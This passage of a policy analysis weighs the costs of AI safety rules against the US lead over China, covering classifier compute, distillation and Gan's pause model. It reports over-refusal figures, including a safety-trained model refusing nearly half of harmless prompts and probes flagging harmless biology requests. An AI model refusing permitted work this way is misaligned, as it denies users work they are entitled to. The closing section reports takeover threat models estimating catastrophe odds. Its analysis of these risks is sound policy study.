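| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, SAVeR² (Sun and colleagues) | 73.35 | 73.84 | +0.49 |

Some scores fell even in the last two rows, where the averages suggest that the safety tax has disappeared. The 14-billion-parameter model's gain came from one extra correct answer on AIME24, a maths exam with only 30 questions, and it lost three points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter model lost six points on a coding test. DeepSeek's full R1 model, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on MMLU. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) had concluded that the available remedies reduced the tax but left a slight loss, and these results mostly fit that conclusion.

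None of this work measures what a frontier developer loses. In the first two studies, researchers added a short burst of safety training to a finished model, which is an easy way to damage it. A large developer can train for safety and reasoning together, as Sun and colleagues did, and has far more compute and staff to look for a method that works. The range in the table, from a loss of 39 points to a small gain, suggests that the effect on capability depends more on how the developer trains the model than on safety itself.

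### Safeguards at run time

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and check its conversations. Anthropic does this with classifiers, separate programs trained to recognise dangerous content, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by the company's researchers, reports that the first practical version added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, that version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

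*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute its safety classifiers use. Anthropic first tried a classifier that reads each answer together with the question, which was harder to fool than the old system but used 50 per cent more compute. It then used a smaller classifier to screen conversations and pass only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Finally, it replaced the smaller classifier with a probe that reads the model's internal calculations. The model performs these calculations anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute, and it passes only about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier.

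The final system needs 3.5 per cent of the extra compute that the old one did. If the old system added 23.7 per cent, the final one adds about 0.8 per cent, which agrees with the figure of roughly 1 per cent in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The final system was also the hardest to break in the company's tests.

These are a developer's figures for its own product, and they cover a narrow set of dangers. The 1 per cent figure is for Claude Opus 4, a large model, and the same classifier would add proportionally more to the cost of a small, cheap one.

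Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on compute to serve 10 million users. A safeguard that adds 23.7 per cent to the compute for each answer would raise the annual bill to $123.7 million, or $2.37 more per user. If the safeguard added only 1 per cent, the bill would rise to $101 million, or 10 cents more per user.

A company that cannot get more chips must either serve fewer users or take chips from research. With the compute that used to serve 10 million users, it can serve about 8.1 million if the older safeguard adds 23.7 per cent to the compute each user needs, or 9.9 million if the newer one adds 1 per cent. If it keeps all its users, and had been dividing its compute equally between serving them and research, the older safeguard would cut its research compute by 23.7 per cent and the newer one by 1 per cent. That loss could slow the development of its next model. The safeguard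 doesn't make the current model any less capable, and the company can switch it off for its own researchers.

### Useful requests refused

Reasoning scores don't measure how often a model refuses harmless prompts, which is where Sun and colleagues' method did worst. Before safety training, their 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67 per cent of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Afterwards it refused 47.67 per cent. Extra training on harmless prompts reduced this to 22.33 per cent but made the model slightly less safe. The near-zero loss in the table appears to belong to the version that refused almost half, because the safety scores published with it match that version's.

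Ordinary users rarely send prompts like these. Anthropic's newest classifiers flagged 0.05 per cent of queries for refusal, or one in 2,000, when run on a month of real traffic. The company describes this as an 87 per cent drop from the original rate of 0.38 per cent. But in Cunningham and colleagues' side-by-side comparison, the previous generation refused only 0.073 per cent, so the new design itself may have contributed less than the 87 per cent figure suggests.

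Even when the average is this low, a few users can face a real burden. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A biologist could be refused regularly while most customers never are, and biology is one of the fields where a country might most want its AI to be useful.

Refusals may also send customers elsewhere. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though the essay notes that the products also differed in other ways. It also argues that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because business customers can easily switch models. By that standard, Anthropic's first classifiers imposed too large a tax, but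 its current ones do not.

### Would developers do it anyway?

Much of what researchers call alignment also makes a model more useful. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. Alignment therefore improved performance on the tasks customers brought to OpenAI, even though some benchmark scores fell.

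The alignment work was still expensive. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* guesses that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3. The process took about nine months, although by the time of the essay OpenAI could produce a good model in about three. Nine months would be a serious delay in a race with China, but OpenAI spent them turning a hard-to-use model into a product its customers preferred, so it had a strong commercial reason to do the work even if no law required it.

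The commercial case is weaker for safeguards against rare disasters. Few customers will pay more for a model because it refuses to help a stranger make a weapon, and those with legitimate questions about dangerous subjects may pay less. Developers have nevertheless adopted some of these safeguards voluntarily. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) announced its first classifiers in February of that year, months before California's governor signed SB 53. The company may have expected regulation, or feared damage to its reputation if its model were used in an attack, but no state safety law for frontier developers yet required it to act.

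The tax could also rise. The essay predicts that current alignment techniques will stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate. Developers would then need new methods, and nobody knows how large the tax on those would be.

### The extra cost of a law

The argument about foreign rivals concerns only the cost that a law adds, which is what developers spend on safety under the law minus what they would have spent anyway. Suppose the company with the $100 million bill already runs a safeguard that adds 1 per cent. A law requiring that safeguard would cost it nothing extra. If the law instead required a stronger one that adds 5 per cent, the company would pay an extra $4 million. A competitor of the same size with no safeguards would pay the full $5 million, so the law adds the most cost for the least careful developers.

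Opponents of regulation sometimes have good reason to worry about even a small extra cost. The essay argues that companies in a competitive market can't afford large alignment taxes unless somebody enforces the same standards on all of them. A national law does that for domestic companies, so they no longer lose customers to each other by being careful. But they could still lose them to foreign companies outside the law.

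The current state laws probably cause almost no additional loss of capability. SB 53 lets developers choose their own safeguards, and a company that wanted to drop one it had promised to use could amend its framework.

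## Would Chinese developers keep advancing if American ones slowed?

A rule that slows American developers helps China only if Chinese developers keep advancing at close to their old pace. Many people assume they would. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*).

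But Chinese developers make some of their progress by quickly following American ones, and they would have less to learn from them if American developers slowed. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who sometimes moves faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If the comparison is right, slowing the United States would slow China too. Whether that would happen depends on how much Chinese developers take from American ones, and how much of it would disappear in a slowdown.

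### What followers take from leaders

The best-documented channel is distillation, or training on another model's outputs. American developers spend more than half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, according to Hindustan Times. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of solving a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Distillation lets a follower skip much of that search by training on the finished solutions.

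The savings from distillation can be large. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful one, the small model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. The examples came from DeepSeek's own model, so this result shows how well distillation works but not how much China relies on American models.

Evidence of that reliance comes mainly from the American companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September the company reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, with Alibaba accounting for about 151 million. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, as Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee.

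China denies the accusations. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, notes that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's counts. Message counts also don't measure how much a model improved by training on those messages. Distillation is an ordinary technique that American companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. Their complaint is that rivals used false identities and broke the terms of service.

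Followers also learn from published methods, and sometimes just from the news that a method exists. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which laboratories put far more effort into a problem once another laboratory has solved it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. DeepSeek's quick release of a rival to OpenAI's first reasoning model fits this pattern.

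Waiting makes training materials cheaper too. Frontier developers pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model can practise, such as a software project with tests to pass. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, sellers often offer the same products more widely and at much lower prices a few months later. If a laboratory can buy them for a tenth of the price, it can give its model the same training and spend the savings elsewhere.

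Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs or gossip, though this probably matters less between countries than between companies in San Francisco. Moreover, many of China's researchers never left the country. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that a growing number stay there to work. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Stanford report which found that the flow of technology experts to the United States had slowed to a trickle. An American slowdown would not take researchers who stayed in China away from Chinese laboratories.

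Spies could steal research secrets or the trained model itself. A stolen model would save a follower more work than training on its answers would, and a thief inside a company's network could take the model before its public release.

Finally, Chinese developers use American chips. According to 80,000 Hours, they buy some legally, including more than a million graphics cards made for gaming and design, and smuggle others in. They get the most computing power by renting chips in foreign data centres, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore. American chips are expected to supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. DeepSeek has adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips, but American officials say it trained the model on smuggled Nvidia ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

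Chips, unlike the other channels, would keep arriving if American developers slowed down. A cap on American companies' compute could free some chips for Chinese firms to rent, unless export rules prevented it. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

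### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most thorough measurements come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines scores from dozens of tests into a single index. It found that Chinese models released up to the end of 2025 trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Estimates for 2026 mostly fall within that range. In July, NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found that two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the institute had put the gap at six to ten months. Later in the year, Epoch AI put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

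The estimated lag depends partly on the method. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points in score. But Epoch AI also calculates that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Progress comes in jumps, so a follower can be only a few months behind the last big release and still score well below it.

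Percentages are even harder to interpret. MeriTalk reports Stanford's finding that the top American model led by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores as 1,503 and 1,464. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so a 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. This narrow lead in popularity can't be converted into months, and it is weak evidence of how the models compare on the hardest tasks.

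All these comparisons are also limited to models that outsiders have been able to test. Epoch AI dates each model from its public release. ChinaTalk argues that this understates the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. To account for this, the newsletter's author adds two months to the lead, a personal estimate that brings it to nine months.

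### The gap without fast-following

Judging how much Chinese developers depend on American progress requires estimating how far behind they would be without it. ChinaTalk relies on an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that starts with compute. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, IFP infers that this advantage alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months.

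The observed lead is only about half that. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which it estimates gains Chinese developers about 6.5 months. It bases this estimate partly on DeepSeek's published results from distilling its R1 model into smaller ones. ChinaTalk calls such evidence useful but scarce.

80,000 Hours says that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. A 16-fold compute advantage, which is four doublings, is worth 13 months. If every doubling is worth the same number of months, each is worth 3.25. Having four times as many chips is two doublings, so it would be worth 6.5 months to Chinese developers.

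The steps rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average lag between public releases | 7 months | Epoch AI's measurements |
| Extra lead from unreleased models | 2 months | ChinaTalk's judgement |
| American advantage in compute | 16-fold | Estimate of both sides' chips |
| Lead that the compute should give | 13 months | IFP's inference from past progress |
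| Ground made up by distillation | 6.5 months | IFP's inference from a few experiments |
| Ground made up by other fast-following | Not quantified | ChinaTalk's judgement |

ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't fast-follow. These figures leave out the extra two months for unreleased models, and adding them makes the estimates hard to reconcile. If the true lag is nine months and the compute advantage alone predicts a 13-month lag, fast-following saves only four months. If it saves 6.5, the lag without it would be 15.5 months, which is more than the compute advantage predicts. ChinaTalk suspects that fast-following saves somewhat more than 6.5 months because it includes more than distillation, and that would widen the mismatch.

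IFP's calculation also attributes all of Chinese developers' gains on American ones to distillation. If Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently than Americans do, some of those gains are due to their engineers. ChinaTalk doubts that they are more efficient, citing an argument by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that laboratories with little compute have no obvious advantage in finding better methods, since those with more can run more experiments. Chinese discoveries also spread to American laboratories.

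Other estimates vary, but most suggest considerable dependence. Hindustan Times puts the gap at three to six months, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks it could almost double without distillation. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of smuggling chips and stealing American advances to keep the gap to one or two years over the next decade, instead of four or five. Those figures are much larger, but they cover a longer period and include the effect of chip smuggling.

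Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, rejects the idea that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without access to American models. He agrees that those models' answers are an efficient way to give a new model its first reasoning skills, but he doesn't think they are the main source of Chinese progress. His view is closer to IFP's estimate than it sounds, because a developer that lost 6.5 months once would suffer a serious setback but could keep improving afterwards.

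### Holding back finished models

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese company matches it in October. The Chinese company appears to be seven months behind but is actually nine months behind. Now suppose a new law makes the American company test each model for another six months, delaying this release to September. In the meantime, the company's researchers use the model and start on the next one.

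The effect on the lead depends on how much the Chinese company relies on the public American model. If it works entirely on its own, it still produces its equivalent in October. If it can't start until the American model is out, it also finishes six months late, in April. The table also includes a company halfway between the two.

| Chinese company's dependence on the public model | Matches it in | Public gap | True gap |
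|---|---|---|---|
| None | October | 1 month | 9 months |
| Half | January | 4 months | 12 months |
| Complete | April | 7 months | 15 months |

The true gap doesn't shrink in any of these cases, and it grows if the Chinese company depends on the American model at all. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that release delays would probably preserve the true lead and might widen it. But in the first two rows the public gap falls sharply, so anyone who judged the law by public rankings would think China was catching up.

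The example makes release delays look slightly better than they are, because Chinese companies could keep learning from older American models, at least for a while. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs* suggests that a model becomes less useful to learn from as others acquire its skills. Claude was an especially good source of examples of agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself, because few other models could do it well, but that advantage was likely to last only months. The effect of a delay would therefore build up gradually. A long delay could also slow the next American model by reducing the sales that fund it.

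Only the public gap matters to customers, though, and a release delay does narrow it. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose money from such a delay, but says the lost revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese laboratories. Mark Zuckerberg therefore has a point about applications when he warns about holding models back "even by a month", but a delay of that length would probably not reduce the United States' lead in the models themselves.

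### Slowing development itself

Input restrictions reduce the American lead more, because they slow the models that American companies have in the laboratory as well as those on sale. ChinaTalk expects them to remove a chunk of the lead but not all of it. The main reason some would remain is that each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up half its compute loses much less than half its lead.

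As a rough estimate from IFP's figures, if the United States halved its compute for AI development and China changed nothing, the American compute advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold. Without fast-following, the expected American lead would eventually shrink from 13 months to 9.75. If fast-following still closed half the gap, Chinese developers would be about 4.9 months behind instead of 6.5. If it still saved them the full 6.5 months, they would be 3.25 months behind.

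The first result seems more likely, since a follower who is closer to the leader has less left to copy. The choice of assumption matters more for a larger cut. If the United States gave up three quarters of its compute, its lead would be about three months under the first assumption and zero under the second.

These figures are based on the past relationship between compute and progress, which might not hold if AI systems start to do much of the research themselves. A rule against using AI for AI research would then give up a source of progress that China could keep. Chinese developers are not obviously far behind in agentic coding, the skill this research requires. ChinaTalk thinks it is where they have learned most from American models and where they are closest to them. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think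 tank. But some researchers at Chinese laboratories told Hindustan Times that such self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have.

The comparison with a water-skier fails if American developers stop completely, because Chinese developers could keep advancing with their own compute. They are 13 months behind on compute alone, so if China's compute kept growing as before, they could reach the American level in roughly that time without copying anything new. Models already on the market would help them get there sooner. After that they might well slow down, with nobody to follow, but they would be in front. Fast-following reduces what the United States would lose from a short or partial slowdown, but it offers much less protection during a long pause.

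Americans also disagree about how much of its lead the country can give up. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody gave her a clear answer. She concluded from the policies they supported that they wanted the largest lead possible.

### Can American companies stop distillation?

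American companies have tried to stop others from copying their models' skills. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning behind their models' answers and look for customers who seem to be collecting training data. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI reports that its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

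Nobody outside the companies appears to have checked these results, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. The protection is also uneven, because a company can hide its model's reasoning but not the output customers pay for, such as a computer program. The measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times.

By late November there were signs that Chinese developers were struggling. Tom's Hardware reported that their gap with American developers could grow to nine months, from between three and six, and that Z.ai had allegedly postponed releases. But the US government had also been cutting off access to rented chips, and Z.ai's delay was attributed to a lack of chips. It is too early to tell how much the measures against distillation contributed.

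If they do work, they weaken part of the case for release delays. A Chinese company that can no longer learn much from American models loses little by waiting longer for the next one. Its situation would move towards the top row of the table above, where a delay preserves the true lead but doesn't widen it. However, the United States would start from a larger lead, so it could slow down for longer before China caught up.

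### How much can China do alone?

Two strong Chinese releases in the summer of 2026 made American leadership look less secure. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking in agentic coding. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the overall gap had fallen to 6 per cent, from between 10 and 15 per cent over the previous year. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and came third in the world on one widely used index. SCSP gives it a score of 158 on Epoch AI's index, against 163 for Claude Fable 5. At a rate of 14 points a year, that five-point gap equals a little over four months of progress.

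The American companies soon widened their lead again. By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). In late November, on the index where Kimi K3 had come third, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one scored 47. The index's publisher had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models.

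It is unclear whether these releases show that Chinese developers can advance without American ones. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, among others, of distillation, so Moonshot's success could come from fast-following. SCSP acknowledges that test scores alone can't separate a company's own progress from what it gained by distillation.

There is better evidence that Chinese engineers have made discoveries of their own. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank that generally supports export controls, examined DeepSeek's methods in 2025 and found that some were "genuinely new", Fortune (2025) reported. He thought it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, even with very strict controls. *The Imitation Trap*, an article in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, says China leads the world in research on making models more efficient.

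The article also argues that Chinese companies mostly use these discoveries to build products like the American ones. It cites someone familiar with DeepSeek who said the company would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. American companies have been showing Chinese ones which goals are worth the money, a form of dependence that message counts don't measure. A slowdown would leave Chinese companies to choose more of their own goals.

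Some Chinese executives already want to advance without copying rivals' models. In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff that the company would not distil them. According to a Chinese report of his remarks, he said that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to surpass the leader. He admitted that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. Even a rich company with skilled staff apparently loses ground when it stops copying, but ByteDance was willing to accept that in the hope of eventually taking the lead. Zhang may also have had a simpler motive, since The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

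Other companies may have less choice than ByteDance, which has income from its other businesses and can offer a weaker model for a while. A start-up that depends on its latest model cannot easily do that. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* objects to treating the whole country as dependent because of accusations against three laboratories. Anthropic has since accused more companies, including Alibaba, but the objection still partly holds. If the most dependent companies fell behind, the most independent ones would lead the Chinese industry, and American policy would have less influence over their pace.

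The best reason to think that cutting off distillation could backfire is that Chinese companies might then learn to reach the frontier themselves. Hindustan Times suggests that the United States may be better off with rivals who copy it than with ones who don't need to. The same concern applies to a slowdown that leaves Chinese companies with fewer new models to copy. AI Under Heaven draws a parallel with the Soviet Union, which copied American computer chips exactly and stayed behind as a result. Without those chips, Soviet engineers would have had to design their own. It is unclear whether they would have done it well, and Chinese developers would have to advance on their own with about a sixteenth of the Americans' compute.

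## How much of a lead would a given cost or delay use up?

Suppose a developer has $1 billion for its next model, and a new safety law adds 2 per cent to the cost of training. If the developer can't raise more money, it must train with about 2 per cent less compute. But developers use several times more compute every year, so it could soon afford the model it first planned. The law shortens the developer's lead by the length of that wait.

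### Turning money into time

Let c be the extra cost as a share of training costs, and let g be the factor by which training compute grows each year. With the same budget, the developer can afford only 1/(1 + c) of the compute it had planned. In t months, compute grows by a factor of g^(t/12), so the developer makes up the loss when g^(t/12) = 1 + c. Solving for t gives the time lost in months:

t = 12 · ln(1 + c) / ln(g)

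If compute grows fivefold a year, regulation that adds 2 per cent to the cost of training uses up about 4.5 days of a lead. Adding 10 per cent uses up about 22 days, and doubling the cost uses up about 5.2 months.

Fivefold growth is slightly faster than the historical average. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. The table gives the time lost at both rates and at a much slower one, a doubling each year.

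| Extra cost, as a share of training | Compute grows 5-fold a year | 4.2-fold | 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.5 days | 5 days | 10 days |
| 10% | 22 days | 24 days | 50 days |
| 25% | 51 days | 57 days | 3.9 months |
| 100% | 5.2 months | 5.8 months | 12 months |

The same cost sets a developer back by more time when its compute is growing slowly, because it needs longer to make up the missing compute. A law could therefore use up more of the lead if investment fell sharply than it would during a boom.

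The 25 per cent row matches the most pessimistic estimate of testing costs discussed earlier, $250 million on a $1 billion model. Even a cost that high would use up less than two months of a lead at either of the faster growth rates. A law would have to cost about 1.56 times as much as the training to use up a seven-month lead at fivefold growth.

If a law raises training costs by a constant percentage, it also delays each model by the same amount, so the delays do not accumulate. A law that adds 2 per cent to the cost of every training run makes each model arrive 4.5 days later than it otherwise would. The delay grows only if the law becomes more expensive relative to training.

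Some of the formula's assumptions make the loss look too large. It assumes that the whole cost comes out of training compute, although a rich company could borrow more or accept a lower profit. It also assumes that progress comes only from compute, but developers keep finding better algorithms. If each doubling of compute corresponds to 3.25 months of progress, as the Institute for Progress's estimate implies, rather than 5.2, a 2 per cent cost uses up less than three days of a lead.

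Other assumptions make the loss look too small. The formula leaves out direct delays, such as a legal review that holds up a training run, which were Rohit Krishnan's main concern. It also doesn't account for AI systems that speed up AI research.

Scott Alexander reaches a similar result more simply in Astral Codex Ten. He starts with a tenfold American advantage in compute, which he thinks gives the US a lead of one to two years. If safety laws add 2 per cent to the cost of training, the advantage falls to about 9.8-fold. At fivefold annual growth, the formula converts a tenfold advantage into a lead of 17.2 months and a 9.8-fold advantage into 17.0.

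Alexander also considers ten such rules, each costing ten times his estimate, and accepts that they could decide a close race. If the costs simply add up, they double the cost of training and the US loses 5.2 months. If they compound, it loses 7.1 months, about the whole of its current lead. His conclusion therefore holds for the laws that exist, but it wouldn't hold for a long series of much more expensive ones.

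### When the leader stops

A rule that halts development takes time directly from the leader. If the follower learns from the leader, it slows down as it gets closer because it has less left to learn, so a leader six months ahead could stop for more than six months before the follower caught up. The leader could stop for only six months if the follower worked alone and at a steady pace.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) models this mathematically. His scenario runs from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, so it does not cover today's competition. He measures capability on a scale from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second, and a leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1.

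If F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's, the follower advances at the rate

dF_B/dt = a_B · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − F_B, 0)

The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research:

- a_B is the speed of that research at the start of the scenario, for a follower whose models have reached the first milestone.
- e^(γt) is the growth in its research capacity as it gets more compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months but that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles once a year.
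- φ(F_B)/φ(0) is the help that the follower's own AI gives its researchers. It rises tenfold between the two milestones.

The part after the plus sign is diffusion, Gan's term for what the follower learns from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap. In his scenario, δ is 10.6 per cent. The "max" stops diffusion once the follower catches up, because there is then no leader to learn from.

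A simpler version, in which the follower's own research stays at a constant speed a, shows how this works. Suppose the leader gains one point of capability a month and the follower keeps pace six points behind, with about 0.8 of its monthly point coming from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader then stops, the follower still gains a full point a month at first. When it has closed half the gap, diffusion gives it only half as much, so it gains about 0.6 points a month. Just before it draws level, it gains little more than 0.2. The first three points take it nearly four months and the last three about eight, so the six-month lead lasts about 12 months.

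Gan's first proposition gives the general result. If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. When u is close to zero, the follower relies mostly on its own research and catches up in about as much time as the original lead. The more the follower relies on diffusion, the longer the leader can wait before the follower catches up.

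Most proposals would slow the leader without stopping it, and Gan's second proposition covers this case. If the leader advances at a steady speed ν, the gap moves towards (ν − a)/δ. The follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research (ν ≥ a), but it eventually overtakes a slower one unless the leader reaches the end of the scenario first.

In the simplified example, if the leader cut its speed by half, its lead would shrink from six points to a little over two and then stay there indefinitely. But if the leader later had to stop altogether, the follower would catch up in just under seven months instead of 12. A slowdown can therefore use up much of the time the leader could later spend paused, even when the follower never overtakes.

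In Gan's full scenario, the leader normally spends half of its compute on capability research, but it could cut that share to 0.86 per cent without ever losing the lead. If it cut the share to 0.5 per cent and spent 25 per cent on safety, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

### Where the 12 months come from

Gan assumes that a follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. He then calculates that, for both to be true, the follower must get 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion. Because he assumed the 12 months, the 81 per cent isn't evidence that catching up would take a year.

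He took the assumptions from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. The group puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. It attributes the difference to fast-following but doesn't show how it calculated the year. It calls the proposals tentative and says it developed them in less than a week. The 18-month scenario comes from an example in the same post. All of these figures are informed judgements, and nobody has measured any of the quantities.

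Gan's estimate of how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion is sensitive to the lead he assumes. In the simpler version of his model, if catching up takes 12 months, diffusion must supply 94 per cent of that progress when the lead is four months and 58 per cent when it is eight.

The catch-up time depends most on the assumed strength of the follower's own research. In Gan's main scenario, that research is as fast as the leader's would be if the leader had only 1.7 per cent of its compute. He also tries stronger followers that start with the same six-month lag. In all but the last row of this table, he reduces diffusion as he strengthens the follower's research, so that the follower's total speed at the start stays the same. The compute column follows from his assumption that quadrupling compute doubles research speed.

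| Follower's research speed, relative to the leader's | Compute needed for it, relative to the leader's | Initial progress from diffusion | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (main scenario) | 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 |
| 0.27 | 7% | 61% | 9.1 |
| 0.42 | 18% | 41% | 7.6 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 0% | 6.0 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 4.4 |

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, faster than its six-month lag, because it has more compute than the leader had when it covered the same ground. (Gan gives this follower no diffusion at all, so a real one that also copied might be quicker.)

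Chinese developers have about 6 per cent as much compute as their American rivals, according to the estimate in the previous section. If they use it as efficiently as the Americans do, their case is close to the second row of the table, and they would take a little over nine months to catch up. The leader would also have to devote at least about 3 per cent of its compute to research to stay ahead, up from under 1 per cent. On this reading, the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year looks somewhat optimistic.

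A lead offers less protection as compute grows. Gan imagines that both countries agree to pause and that the follower later breaks the agreement in secret. If it does so on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7, because it has more chips by then even though the capability gap hasn't changed. Gan calculates that such an agreement would be worth the cost of monitoring for about 19 months, or about 11 if compute doubled every three months. Both estimates depend on values he chose for what each government would gain or lose, and he says there is no evidence to guide his choice of the most important of them.

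However, a leader that is overtaken during a pause might still win the race. In Gan's scenario, the leader pauses for three years and falls behind, but still reaches the final milestone first. It keeps adding chips during the pause, so when it restarts, it needs less than four months for work that would have taken 18. The follower progresses slowly once it is ahead because it can no longer learn from the leader's advances. The harm from a long pause in this model therefore depends on what the follower could do with a temporary lead, for example in a military crisis. The result also assumes that investors would keep paying for chips that the leader couldn't use to improve its models, which seems doubtful.

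### Why slowing down late can backfire

The AI Futures Project proposes slowing down because it fears that people will lose control of AI. In its example, a full-speed race through the 18 months has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. A regulator that capped each company's risk could reduce that chance to around 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan also uses these figures in his model.

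He assumes that danger comes both from using a powerful model and from training a stronger one. Safety research lowers both dangers for all later models. The follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate and never slows down, so the follower's AI could also cause a catastrophe.

The table gives the overall chance of catastrophe under several rules that only the leader follows. The two middle columns assume that all danger ends when the first country reaches the final milestone, perhaps because it can use its AI to stop others from causing a disaster. The last column assumes that both countries continue until they reach that milestone.

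| Rule for the leader | Chance of catastrophe | Part caused by the follower | Chance if both countries carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full-speed race) | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with more safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
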